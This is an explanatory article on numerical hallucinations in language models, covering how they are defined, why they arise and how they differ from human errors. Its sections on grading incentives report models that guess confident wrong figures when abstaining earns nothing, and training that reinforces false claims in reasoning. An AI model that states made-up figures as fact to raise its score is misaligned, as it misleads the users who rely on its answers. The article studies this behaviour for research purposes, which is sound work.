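# Numerical hallucinations in large language models: fabricated prices, ages, dates and statistics, and how they are detected

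## What counts as a numerical hallucination?

A numerical hallucination is a number in a language model's text that is factually wrong, or that the model's source document contradicts or does not support. It can be a price, an age, a date, a score or a statistic. These numbers usually have the right format and a plausible size, so a reader who does not know the true value has little reason to doubt them.

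A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software adds one that scores well to the text. The model produces figures the same way it produces words. To state how many yards a quarterback threw for, it continues the sentence with digits that are likely given the text so far. It does not look the number up unless a developer has connected it to a search engine or a database.

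*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, defines hallucination as fluent, well-formed output without support in the model's input, in the documents it has retrieved, or in the world. The definition does not require a confident tone. A model can hedge a well-supported claim and state an unsupported one flatly, so tone does not reliably distinguish supported figures from unsupported ones.

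### Faithfulness, factuality and how to score a checker

That definition combines two standards, faithfulness and factuality. Faithfulness is agreement with the source the model has to work from, such as a document, table or database, and factuality is agreement with the world. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to detect hallucinations, counts a failure on either standard as a hallucination. A figure can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a company's press release misprints a price rise of 12% as 21%. A summary that repeats the 21% is faithful but false, while one that gives 12%, because the correct value was in the model's training data, is true but unfaithful.

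Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta's research lab FAIR, that hallucination should be separated from factual error. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to in training or in its input. One of their examples is a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", the answer is factually correct but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names the Tokyo Games as the latest is now wrong, but it has not hallucinated. The distinction matters for figures because many of them, such as ages, populations and share prices, keep changing after training stops.

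Whichever definition a researcher picks, precision, recall and F1 measure how well a person or program finds the wrong figures. Precision is the share of flagged figures that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong figures that are flagged. Say a match report contains 20 figures, five of them wrong, and a checker flags four, of which three are wrong. Its precision is 3/4 (75%) and its recall is 3/5 (60%). A checker that flagged all 20 would have perfect recall but a precision of only 25%. Researchers therefore often combine the two scores in F1, their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower score than to the higher one. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67, for the first checker and 0.40 for the one that flags everything.

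### "Numeric nuisance" and "bothersome numbers"

An early label for numerical hallucinations, "numeric nuisance", comes from *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), which sorts hallucinations into six types. A numeric nuisance is a factually wrong number attached to a past event, such as a date, an age or a sum of money. The other five types are wrongly expanded acronyms, invented people ("generated golem"), invented quotations ("virtual voice"), wrong places, and "time wrap", in which a model combines events from different periods.

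Their example of a numeric nuisance is a response to a prompt about layoffs at Twitter. The model wrote that the company was cutting its workforce by 8%, "or roughly 600 people". The authors correct this to 200 people, or roughly 10%.

A year later the group cut the six types to four. In Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2024), *FACtual enTailment fOr hallucInation Detection*, "numeric nuisance" became "bothersome numbers", defined as cases in which a model generates fictional numerical values, such as a price, an age or a date. The definition is unchanged in the version published at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing, as Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2025), *FACTOID*. The new list drops acronyms and invented quotations. The group describes it as a streamlined form of the 2023 list, without a few rare categories, but invented quotations were the most common type in HILT,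 the dataset that accompanied the 2023 paper.

The 2023 definition applied only to past events and included a test, which was to compare the value with the facts. The later, simpler definition drops both the restriction and the test. It is left with the word "fictional", which suggests a figure that has no basis, and the example in the FACTOID paper does not fit that description well.

### The Mahomes example

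Rawte and colleagues give an example from American football. They start with a line of news praising the quarterback Patrick Mahomes for his part in Kansas City's victory over the Philadelphia Eagles in Super Bowl LVII, on February 12, 2023. The model continued, "He completed 26-of-38 passes for 286 yards and two touchdowns". They compare this with an unfinished factual statement that Mahomes threw for 182 yards.

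The paper's line of fact refutes only one of the four figures in the model's sentence, but the other three are also wrong. The official game summary from the NFL (2023) has Mahomes completing 21 of 27 passes for 182 yards and three touchdowns, and the Philadelphia Eagles' *Box Score* gives the same numbers.

| Mahomes's passing | Model's sentence | Super Bowl LVII (2023) | Super Bowl LIV (2020) |
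|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 26 | 21 | 26 |
| Attempts | 38 | 27 | 42 |
| Yards | 286 | 182 | 286 |
| Touchdown passes | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Three of the four "fictional" values in the last column match another Super Bowl that Mahomes had won three years earlier, against the San Francisco 49ers. The NFL's summary of that game (2020) lists 26 completions, 286 yards and two touchdown passes. These values therefore appear to be real ones from the wrong game. This inference rests on the match and not on an examination of the model, but all three numbers are unlikely to match by chance.

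The source of the 38 is harder to identify. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the opposing quarterback, Jalen Hurts, completed 27 of 38 passes in the 2023 game, so the 38 may be his number of attempts. But 38 was also Kansas City's final score that night. A two-digit number will often match something in a sports record by chance, so either match is weak evidence of where the number came from.

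A wrong figure is harder to catch when it is a real figure from another event than when it matches no event at all. A search for Mahomes, "Super Bowl" and "286 yards" leads to the NFL's report on the 2020 game, in which he completed 26 of 42 passes for 286 yards. A hasty checker could take that report as confirmation.

### Six ways a figure goes wrong

On this reading, the Mahomes sentence is a case of the wrong referent. A figure's referent is the person, quantity, unit and period it belongs to. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025), a study of why models favour low digits, includes a smaller example. A version of Meta's Llama model was asked to double the last term of a sequence that ended 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, and it named the second-to-last term, 1.81, as the last.

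Other figures have no basis in the source or in any record, and the term "fabricated number" fits these. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) further trained a model on financial text and then had it summarize financial documents. The amount "USD 3.3 billion" kept appearing in summaries of unrelated documents, whatever they contained.

A figure is miscopied when the source given to the model contains the correct value but the model writes a different one, such as 4,851 units when a table lists 4,815. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) treats this as a distinct type of error. The study uses an AI judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's text, to compare the values in an answer with those in the table while ignoring errors of reasoning or calculation.

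Miscalculation is the reverse case, where the inputs are right and the arithmetic is wrong. One test item from Shao and colleagues is 81,190 divided by 2. A model that answered 40,495 instead of 40,595 would have read both numbers correctly but divided incorrectly. The final answer alone does not always show which error occurred. In the sequence task above, a model that correctly doubles 1.81 gets 3.62, but the right answer is 16.52. Someone who saw only the 3.62 might blame the multiplication.

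The remaining two faults lie partly outside the model. A figure can be out of date, as when a model gives a politician's age as 61 because she was 61 when its training data ended. Or the model can accurately copy a wrong figure from its source, as when the summary repeats the misprinted 21% from the press release.

How many of these faults the definitions cover depends on how literally they are read. Numeric nuisance is judged against the facts, so it covers any wrong value about a past event, whatever its origin, including the misprinted 21%. It does not cover a wrong answer to a bare arithmetic question, which is not about an event, or a true figure that differs from the source. Strictly, "fictional" covers only invented figures, but given the Mahomes example it must also cover wrong referents, and it probably covers miscopied values too. The word is a poor fit for outdated figures, which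 were once true, and for figures from a false source, which somebody did publish. Bang and colleagues exclude both kinds because they do not count an answer as a hallucination if some part of the training data supports it, however wrong it is.

Shao and colleagues note that there is "no universally accepted definition of numerical hallucination". They use the term broadly for numerically incorrect, inconsistent or implausible output, including miscounting, wrong reproduction, inappropriate substitution and fabricated values. Differing definitions make it hard to say how often hallucinations occur. *LAAF* classifies hallucinations of all kinds but assigns no overall frequency to its types, because the underlying studies use incompatible definitions, prompts and domains. The same caution applies to any single rate for wrong numbers.

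### Rounding, missing records and numbers that measure nothing

Even with a definition, some figures are hard to classify, commonly because they are rounded. "Mahomes threw for about 180 yards" would ordinarily be considered correct, although the box score has 182. A checker therefore needs a tolerance, which is the largest difference from the source value that still counts as correct. With a tolerance of 5%, anything from 173 to 191 yards would pass. "Nearly 200" would fail, though many sportswriters would accept it. No single percentage suits every kind of figure. Reporting two touchdowns instead of three is an error, not rounding, and a tolerance of 1% on the year 2023 would accept a date that is wrong by twenty years.

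Words like "about" and "roughly" widen the tolerance without removing it. In the Twitter example, it is arguable whether 8% matches "roughly 10%", but "roughly 600 people" does not match 200 unless the two numbers are about different things. If 600 people are 8% of the workforce, the company has 7,500 employees, whereas if 200 people are about 10%, it has around 2,000. This gap suggests that the model's sentence and the correction could describe different rounds of layoffs.

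A reference figure can therefore count something different from the figure it is used to correct. *"Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting* (Rawte, Priya and colleagues, 2024), a related paper from the same group, illustrates number errors with a claim about Robert Hébras, who survived a Nazi massacre in a French village in 1944. The model wrote that Hébras was one of seven men who escaped. The correction is that only six wounded people survived, hidden under corpses. The difference may not be an error, because one number counts men who escaped and the other counts wounded survivors, and the example does not establish that these are the same group.

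Sometimes there is no reference figure. Suppose a model writes that a bakery sold 340 loaves on its opening day in 1962, but nobody kept a record of the sales. Xu and colleagues call this "fictional attribution", a class that covers claims about real people or things that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove. The 2023 definition of numeric nuisance does not cover the bakery figure, because the figure contradicts no known fact, but a definition that requires support would cover it. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on peer reviews of scientific papers, counts a reviewer's claim as hallucinated if the paper under review contradicts it or fails to support it. That rule is easy to apply when there is one paper to search. When the support could be in any source, a checker may call a claim unsupported only because they stopped looking.

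Quantities can also appear without digits. Li and Liu sort financial hallucinations by how hard they are to detect, from explicit currency amounts such as "USD 1.3 billion", through bare figures such as "growth of 11%", to statements like "maintained stable debt levels". The last kind can make a baseless claim about a quantity without giving a figure to look up. Lin and colleagues restrict their number class to explicit numeric values, which would exclude the statement about debt.

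The opposite case is a number that doesn't measure anything, such as a page or table number. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which classifies wrong answers to questions about scholarly articles, includes a model that cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of an article with four tables. The schema classifies these errors as invented document structure and puts made-up statistics under a separate heading. Both are made up, and a checker can catch the false page number by counting pages. But it seems sensible to count them separately, because a false page number sends readers to the wrong place, while a false statistic can misinform them about the subject.

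### Dates

Dates are the least settled case. FACTOID lists them in its definition of "bothersome numbers" but also has a separate class, "temporal issue", for text that combines events from different timelines. The overlap already existed in 2023, when the definition of "numeric nuisance" listed dates first and "time wrap" was a separate type.

The 2023 example of time wrap suggests a way to separate number errors from temporal ones. A model named Barack Obama as the US president during the war in Ukraine, when the president was Joe Biden. That statement contains no figure to correct. A wrong date for a real event could therefore count as a number error, and a person or event from the wrong period as a temporal error.

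The group's later examples do not follow this distinction. The temporal example in the FACTOID paper says that Jürgen Flimm became artistic director of the Salzburg Festival in 1991, and the paper's correction is that Gerard Mortier got the post that year. An editor could fix the sentence by changing the name or, if Flimm held the post at some other time, the year. In the paper with the Hébras example, Rawte and colleagues describe a model that dates the shooting-down of a Chinese spy balloon to April 3, 2020, instead of February 4, 2023. Only the date is wrong, yet they classify the error under "time" and not under "number". By contrast, *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark on summaries of novels, counts dates as numerical. It instructs a model to plant numerical hallucinations by altering a quantity, an age, a date or an amount.

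Other numerical errors are also classified under other categories. The paper with the balloon example gives age as its typical number error, but lists three invented students, aged 17, 20 and 19, under "person". The FACTOID example of a wrong place is an earthquake report that also has the wrong magnitude. Anyone who counts only the examples under "number" will miss these errors. The Mahomes sentence is similarly ambiguous. If its figures do come from the 2020 Super Bowl, the model combined events from two different years, so the standard example of a bothersome number also meets the paper's definition of a temporal issue.

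## Why do language models make up numbers?

A language model makes up a number when the sentence it is writing needs one that its training data did not establish. Suppose the text so far reads "The bridge opened in 1931 and cost". Nearly every natural continuation is a sum of money, so the model gives a currency sign a high score as the next token, and digits follow. If the training data gave the cost of this bridge many times, one amount scores far above the rest. Otherwise, general patterns still narrow the choice, since a large bridge of that period probably cost millions of dollars rather than hundreds. But many amounts fit those patterns about equally well, and the software picks among them, typically by a random draw weighted by the scores, which is called sampling. Once "$4" is in the text, the next tokens have to fit it, and the result may be "$4.2 million", with nothing in the sentence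 to show the reader that "$3.7 million" was almost as likely.

People who do not know what a bridge cost rarely write about its cost, so the training data probably contains few sentences like "The bridge cost an unknown amount", although they are as grammatical as sentences that give a figure.

A language model may guess a number even when told to answer only if it knows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to respond only if it knew, and to give the day and month as two-digit numbers. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". These answers fit the requested format but are all wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

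### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech use birthdays as their main example of an arbitrary fact. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, whereas it can often spell a new English word after seeing many others, because spelling has patterns. The researchers prove that a model trained to imitate text containing arbitrary facts will get some of them wrong, even if every statement in that text is true.

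The proof starts by comparing two tasks, writing a true statement and recognizing one. Any language model can be used to sort a set of birthday statements, half of them true and half random false ones. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and as false otherwise. The paper shows that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus some small corrections. For people whose birthdays were not in the training data, the sorting error rate is 50%, because the model's output cannot depend on a date it never received. A model that gives dates for these people will therefore be wrong nearly 100% of the time.

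How often do such people come up? The paper borrows a method from Alan Turing for estimating how much a sample has missed. If one in five birthday statements in a body of text concerns a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about one in five further statements would concern somebody new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, written sr. Their theorem then gives a lower limit for the error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

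err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are wrong, and N is the number of training examples. |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if this varies between questions. It is 364 for a birthday in a fixed format.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance. For a language model, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the sorting threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. This tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the predictions. A model that always wrote "I don't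 know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large, because most of the text it was trained to imitate contains answers.

The theorem rests on several simplifying assumptions:

- The training data contains no false statements.
- Each question has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is independent of the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
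- The questions put to the model come from the same distribution as those in its training data.
- "I don't know" counts as a valid response.

Errors in training data and unexpected questions from users probably both raise the error rate. The assumption that all values are equally likely fits most figures less well than it fits birthdays. Few quarterbacks throw for 12 yards or 700 yards in a game, so a model can rule out many wrong values, but it still has to choose among the plausible ones.

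### A worked example

Suppose the training data contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 0.20. Subtracting the second term (2/364, or about 0.005) and the third (about 0.015) leaves 0.18, so if the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 18% of its responses to birthday questions will be wrong.

With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the lower limit falls below 8%. With 10,000 statements, the limit is negative and so excludes no error rate. According to the paper's introduction, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of them. This simpler rule is a reasonable approximation only for a very large body of text.

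The theorem uses singletons, the facts that appear once in the training data, to estimate how common unseen facts are. It does not claim that models get the singletons wrong. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm that memorizes every birthday in the training data, including the singletons, and picks random dates for some of the other people. Its error rate is close to the lower limit, at most about 20.1% in the first example, and all its errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw.

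Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the theorem, without questions or "I don't know" responses, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about zero as the share of facts seen once increased. They also deliberately made models miscalibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases, which fits the role of δ in the formula.

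The theorem does not explain every wrong figure. It fits country capitals, which appear so often that their singleton rate is near zero, and which models rarely get wrong. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 *Nature* version of the paper, points out that models have often invented references to books and articles, although publications are usually mentioned several times. Mahomes's passing figures are probably a similar case. Many newspapers printed them, so if the model's training data extended past the 2023 Super Bowl, rarity does not explain the error well.

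Kalai and colleagues attribute some of these errors to a poor model, meaning one that represents a type of fact badly. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The right answer is 1, and the question doesn't depend on a rare fact. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

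### Why grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage because of how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave to a fair answer containing a hallucination.

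The *Nature* version compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of which ask for dates or other numbers. The researchers first asked the questions in the usual way and then told the models that they would get no credit for abstaining.

| Model | Instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
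| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No credit for abstaining | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No credit for abstaining | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Accuracy on the plain questions ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers. In the third row, where abstaining had no advantage, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything. Its correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong ones by about 56, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

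The proposed remedy is to state the scoring in the question. For example, a wrong answer might lose three points, a correct one earn one, and "I don't know" earn zero. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The remedy was tested on four leading models of the time, using a simple safeguard that generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, in one case from 0.49 to 0.36. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested. The experiment covers only one benchmark and one safeguard. It shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but it doesn't show that this is why developers released models that guess.

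Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that hallucination follows from the architecture of language models, which learn associations between words and have no internal representation of what they do or do not know. They reject the explanation that models hallucinate because grading rewards guessing, and argue that better grading can reduce guessing but cannot remove its cause. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks the answer if the check fails. They report that this prevented all false answers in their tests.

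Their criticism is partly aimed at a claim that Kalai and colleagues do not make. Half of the 2025 paper is about errors that arise in pretraining, before any benchmark matters. The GPT-5-mini results also count against the idea that a model has no usable signal of its own uncertainty, since its abstentions were far from random. The external checker's success is not very surprising, because looking up a figure works when a reliable database contains it. Kalai and colleagues agree that a system would not hallucinate if it used only a question-answer database and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". OpenAI's summary of the research for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

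*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) raises a narrower objection, that the grading argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average. In an open answer, guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some information that makes its guess better than random. For figures, it usually has information about the format and plausible range, but the expected gain can be tiny.

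If incentives matter, changing them in training should change behavior. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" when uncertain. A moderate reward cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Adjusting the reward changed the balance between avoiding wrong answers and preserving accuracy.

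Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found another way rewards can produce false figures. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training often rewards all of it if the final answer is correct. In their example, a model correctly names Mount Everest but writes along the way that it is 3,000 meters tall, about a third of its real height. The reward then reinforces the false height along with the correct answer.

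They trained six open models this way and used multiple-choice questions to test whether the models later picked their own earlier falsehoods. The rate of picking falsehoods from rewarded chains rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for falsehoods that training had not rewarded. Whether the model had retracted the claim later in the chain made almost no difference. The models also became less likely to abstain on these questions. The researchers acknowledge that picking a false option from a list differs from volunteering it, but the probability of writing the falsehoods also rose.

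### Benford's law and the preference for low digits

The explanations so far do not predict which wrong number a model will write. Shao and colleagues look for an answer in Benford's law, a regularity that the physicist Frank Benford confirmed in over 20 datasets in 1938. In many collections of real figures, the share of numbers that start with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the first digit of a number is 1 in 30.1% of cases, 2 in 17.6% and 9 in 4.6%. Shao and colleagues counted digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a public training corpus of 22.4 terabytes, and found that the frequencies followed the law closely. They asked whether models trained on such text write low digits too often.

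One benchmark tests whether language models write some digits more often than they should. It has seven kinds of arithmetic problem: addition or subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating a function, finding the nearest whole-number root, solving a linear equation and continuing a sequence. Each kind has more than 1,000 problems. The digits 0 to 9 appear equally often in the correct answers, so a model with no bias toward particular digits would write each one about 10% of the time.

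All six open models they tested overproduced low digits. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits in Mistral-7B's answers, while 8 and 9 were scarce. They also recorded the first digit at which each wrong answer differed from the correct one. In the earlier division example, where the answer given was 40,495 instead of 40,595, that digit is the 4 in the hundreds place. These first wrong digits were skewed even more towards low values, and their distribution was close to Benford's. The researchers could not do this analysis for two of the models, because their tokens can hold several digits.

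Next, they looked for the preference inside the models. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the state after each layer into scores for the next token. The preference for low digits appeared mainly in the last layers, in components called feed-forward networks. The researchers scored each neuron in these networks by how strongly it favored each digit. Summed over the whole model, these scores had a correlation of 0.949 with the frequencies of the digits in the corpus. But that correlation rests on at most ten points, one per digit, and any two quantities that both decline fairly steadily from 1 to 9 will be strongly correlated.

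The most direct evidence comes from a pruning test, in which researchers switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favored the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. They compared the results on four of the seven tasks. In one example, a model had correctly reduced an equation to 366k = 5856 but gave the answer as 161. With the neurons off, it gave the correct answer, 16.

Such repairs were uncommon. Pruning corrected between 0.18% and 5.05% of all test items, depending on the model and task. Overall accuracy changed by between −1.42 and +1.34 percentage points, so pruning also made some correct answers wrong. On linear equations, for instance, pruning corrected Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 5.05% of items but raised its accuracy by only 0.68 points, so about 4.4% of items must have gone from right to wrong. On whole-number roots, the model lost more correct answers than it gained.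 The authors argue that the repairs are unlikely to be coincidental, but their results table has no comparison with switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Without one, it is hard to know how many answers any small disturbance would have corrected.

The paper's abstract describes causal evidence that digit bias from pretraining can affect a model's behavior. However, its limitations section does "not claim a causal relationship" between digit frequencies in the training data and biased output, because that would require experiments during training. The paper still provides some evidence that certain neurons push models towards the digit 1 and sometimes cause an error.

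The models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Every task was arithmetic, so it is unclear whether the same bias shapes invented prices or populations. Real prices and populations also tend to start with low digits, so a preference for low digits would often favor the correct first digit.

### How models split and represent numbers

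Before a model processes a number, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) explains that the Qwen models and early versions of Llama treat every digit as a token, while GPT-style tokenizers group digits in threes, starting from the left. The second method splits 12345 into 123 and 45, but 2345 into 234 and 5. The last token covers tens and units in the first number but only units in the second, which makes the columns harder to line up. In experiments the paper reviews, models did better at arithmetic when the grouping started from the right or when each digit had its own token.

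Splitting may also explain a well-known mistake, the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the two numbers often become "9", ".", "11" and "9", ".", "9". A model that compares the last pieces as whole numbers would choose 9.11, because 11 is larger than 9.

Other research suggests that models give too little weight to the leading digits of a number, however the tokenizer splits it. In 4,815, adding one to the first digit changes the value a thousand times as much as adding one to the fourth. *MoMaTune* (2026), which presents a method for training models on numerical records, found that the first digit had only 1.12 to 2.14 times as much influence as the fourth on the internal representations of seven pretrained models. The results for models that split numbers into single digits overlapped completely with those for models that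 split them into groups of digits.

Models can, by contrast, represent the final digit very well. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 can be read almost perfectly from several models' representations of number tokens. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit. Some counting errors are consistent with this. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash counted long lists, and 32 of its 47 errors beyond a certain length were exactly 100 too low. Those totals had the right last digit and looked precise despite being seriously wrong. The two papers tested different models in different ways, so the connection is only suggestive.

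Models represent the approximate size of a number on a compressed, roughly logarithmic scale, according to *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026). On this scale, 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 1,000 and 2,000, and 4,815 and 4,851 almost coincide. Even so, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that a simple decoder can usually read the exact integer from the representation of a single number token. Longer numbers in real text are harder to decode.

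Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested how well models use this information by asking which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Two of them almost always named the second number, whatever the values. Yet a simple classifier that read the seven models' internal states picked the larger number in more than 93% of cases. Larger models did much better, with GPT-4.1 at 94%. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the task) raised the small models' average from 57% to 92%.

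In scientific papers, the information about size was also imprecise. Estimates of numbers from one model's internal state had a median error of 19%. An error that large would turn 182 yards into roughly 147 or 217, both believable totals for a quarterback.

A better encoding could remove some of these problems. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (2025) represents each number as one token, based on the binary format that computers use for decimals. Even small models then learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. This should help with calculation and comparison, but it cannot supply a birthday or a price that was missing from the training data.

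### Why a model miscopies a figure in front of it

A model has no command for copying a figure exactly from a document. The figure's presence there only makes the right tokens more likely, so the model can still get it wrong. In one example from the pruning test, a model had to solve an equation containing the number 14100 but wrote 14110 when it restated the equation.

Researchers have traced copying to parts of the model called induction heads, which find an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and make whatever came next there more likely. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meaning, which are useful in translation. Disabling the exact-copying heads left models unable to repeat text verbatim. Copying by meaning can produce an acceptable synonym for a word, but a number has to be exact.

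The heads work by resemblance, so repetition in the source can cause copying errors. In *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly but made mistakes with meaningless filler text, in which the same words recur in different places, sometimes continuing from the wrong occurrence. A financial table also repeats the same row labels and units under every year, so a model could easily take a value from the neighboring column. Preliminary experiments in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* offer some support for the idea that attention is involved. Increasing the model's attention to the whole table just before it cited a value reduced later errors, though the researchers did not test this at scale.

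Longer lists also make errors more likely, since each copied item is another chance for a mistake. If a model copies each number correctly 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of copying 100 numbers without error, a 5% chance for 300 and less than 1% for 500. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to copy lists of long decimals, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, into computer code. About 41% of the runs with 100 numbers were perfect, but all 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers contained errors.

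That drop is steeper than a constant error rate would produce, and much of it was not ordinary miscopying. The test counted a number as missing whether the model altered it or left it out. In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers, the output contained none of them. The best runs with 500 numbers stopped at around 270, which could reflect a limit on output length. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reviews similar experiments, including one in which leading models copied random strings almost flawlessly but lost their place in long runs of one repeated character.

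Models copy a single figure from a short text much more reliably. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave nine models word problems with increasingly large numbers and examined 100 responses per model at each of the three highest levels. At the highest level, Qwen 2.5 7B miscopied a number in four of its 100 responses, and three other small models each did so in one. GPT-4o made no copying errors at any of these levels.

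A model can also give a wrong number by copying the wrong one from the text it is working from. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), researchers altered worked solutions that small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, had to finish. The models tended to repeat whichever number stood where the answer normally goes, even if it was wrong. When that number was a subtotal from an earlier step, a Qwen model gave it as the final answer 86% of the time.

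## How do fabricated figures differ from correct ones?

A single fabricated figure usually looks just like a correct one. Some wrong figures stand out because they are absurdly large or small or contradict another number in the same text. Statistical tests can also expose invented numbers, but only when there are many to examine.

### Number errors by people and by models

Newspaper corrections are a useful record of the number errors that people make. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei published from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 79 concerned numbers and 121 single words, often names. The other 34 were grammatical slips or errors spanning a whole phrase. The researchers, who work for the newspaper's publisher, later sorted 122 newer corrections and found a similar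 mix.

| Type of number error | Printed | Correct | 2020–2023 | January 2024–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (same number of digits) | 30 million yen | 35 million yen | 29 | 20 |
| Date | June 2020 | June 2021 | 24 | 10 |
| Scale (different number of digits) | 2 tons | 20,000 tons | 15 | 9 |
| Unit or period | per barrel | per gallon | 11 | 6 |

About a third of the number errors in each period were mistakes in scale or unit. In Japanese, for example, omitting the single character for "ten thousand" turns 20,000 tons into 2 tons.

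Model errors looked different from human ones. The researchers applied the same categories to 375 wrong answers to numerical questions in HaluEval, a benchmark of false answers written by ChatGPT. Most gave a wrong number with as many digits as the correct one. The researchers also examined 245 wrong answers in JTruthfulQA, a Japanese test of truthfulness. Across both sets, only one error was a slip of scale, a slip of unit or a wrongly chosen Japanese character. The researchers concluded that these three types are characteristic of human writing.

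The Mahomes sentence fits this pattern, since each of its four wrong figures has as many digits as the correct figure. This kind of error is also to be expected from a model that selects among plausible continuations.

However, the evidence from HaluEval is weak because ChatGPT was deliberately made to give false answers, and a number of the right length makes a convincing false answer. The model's unintended errors could be different. The errors in JTruthfulQA arose naturally, but many were mix-ups between names, such as those of two Japanese prime ministers, so they are less informative about numbers. Models can get the scale wrong in arithmetic. Shao and colleagues give the example of a model that answered 161 instead of 16.

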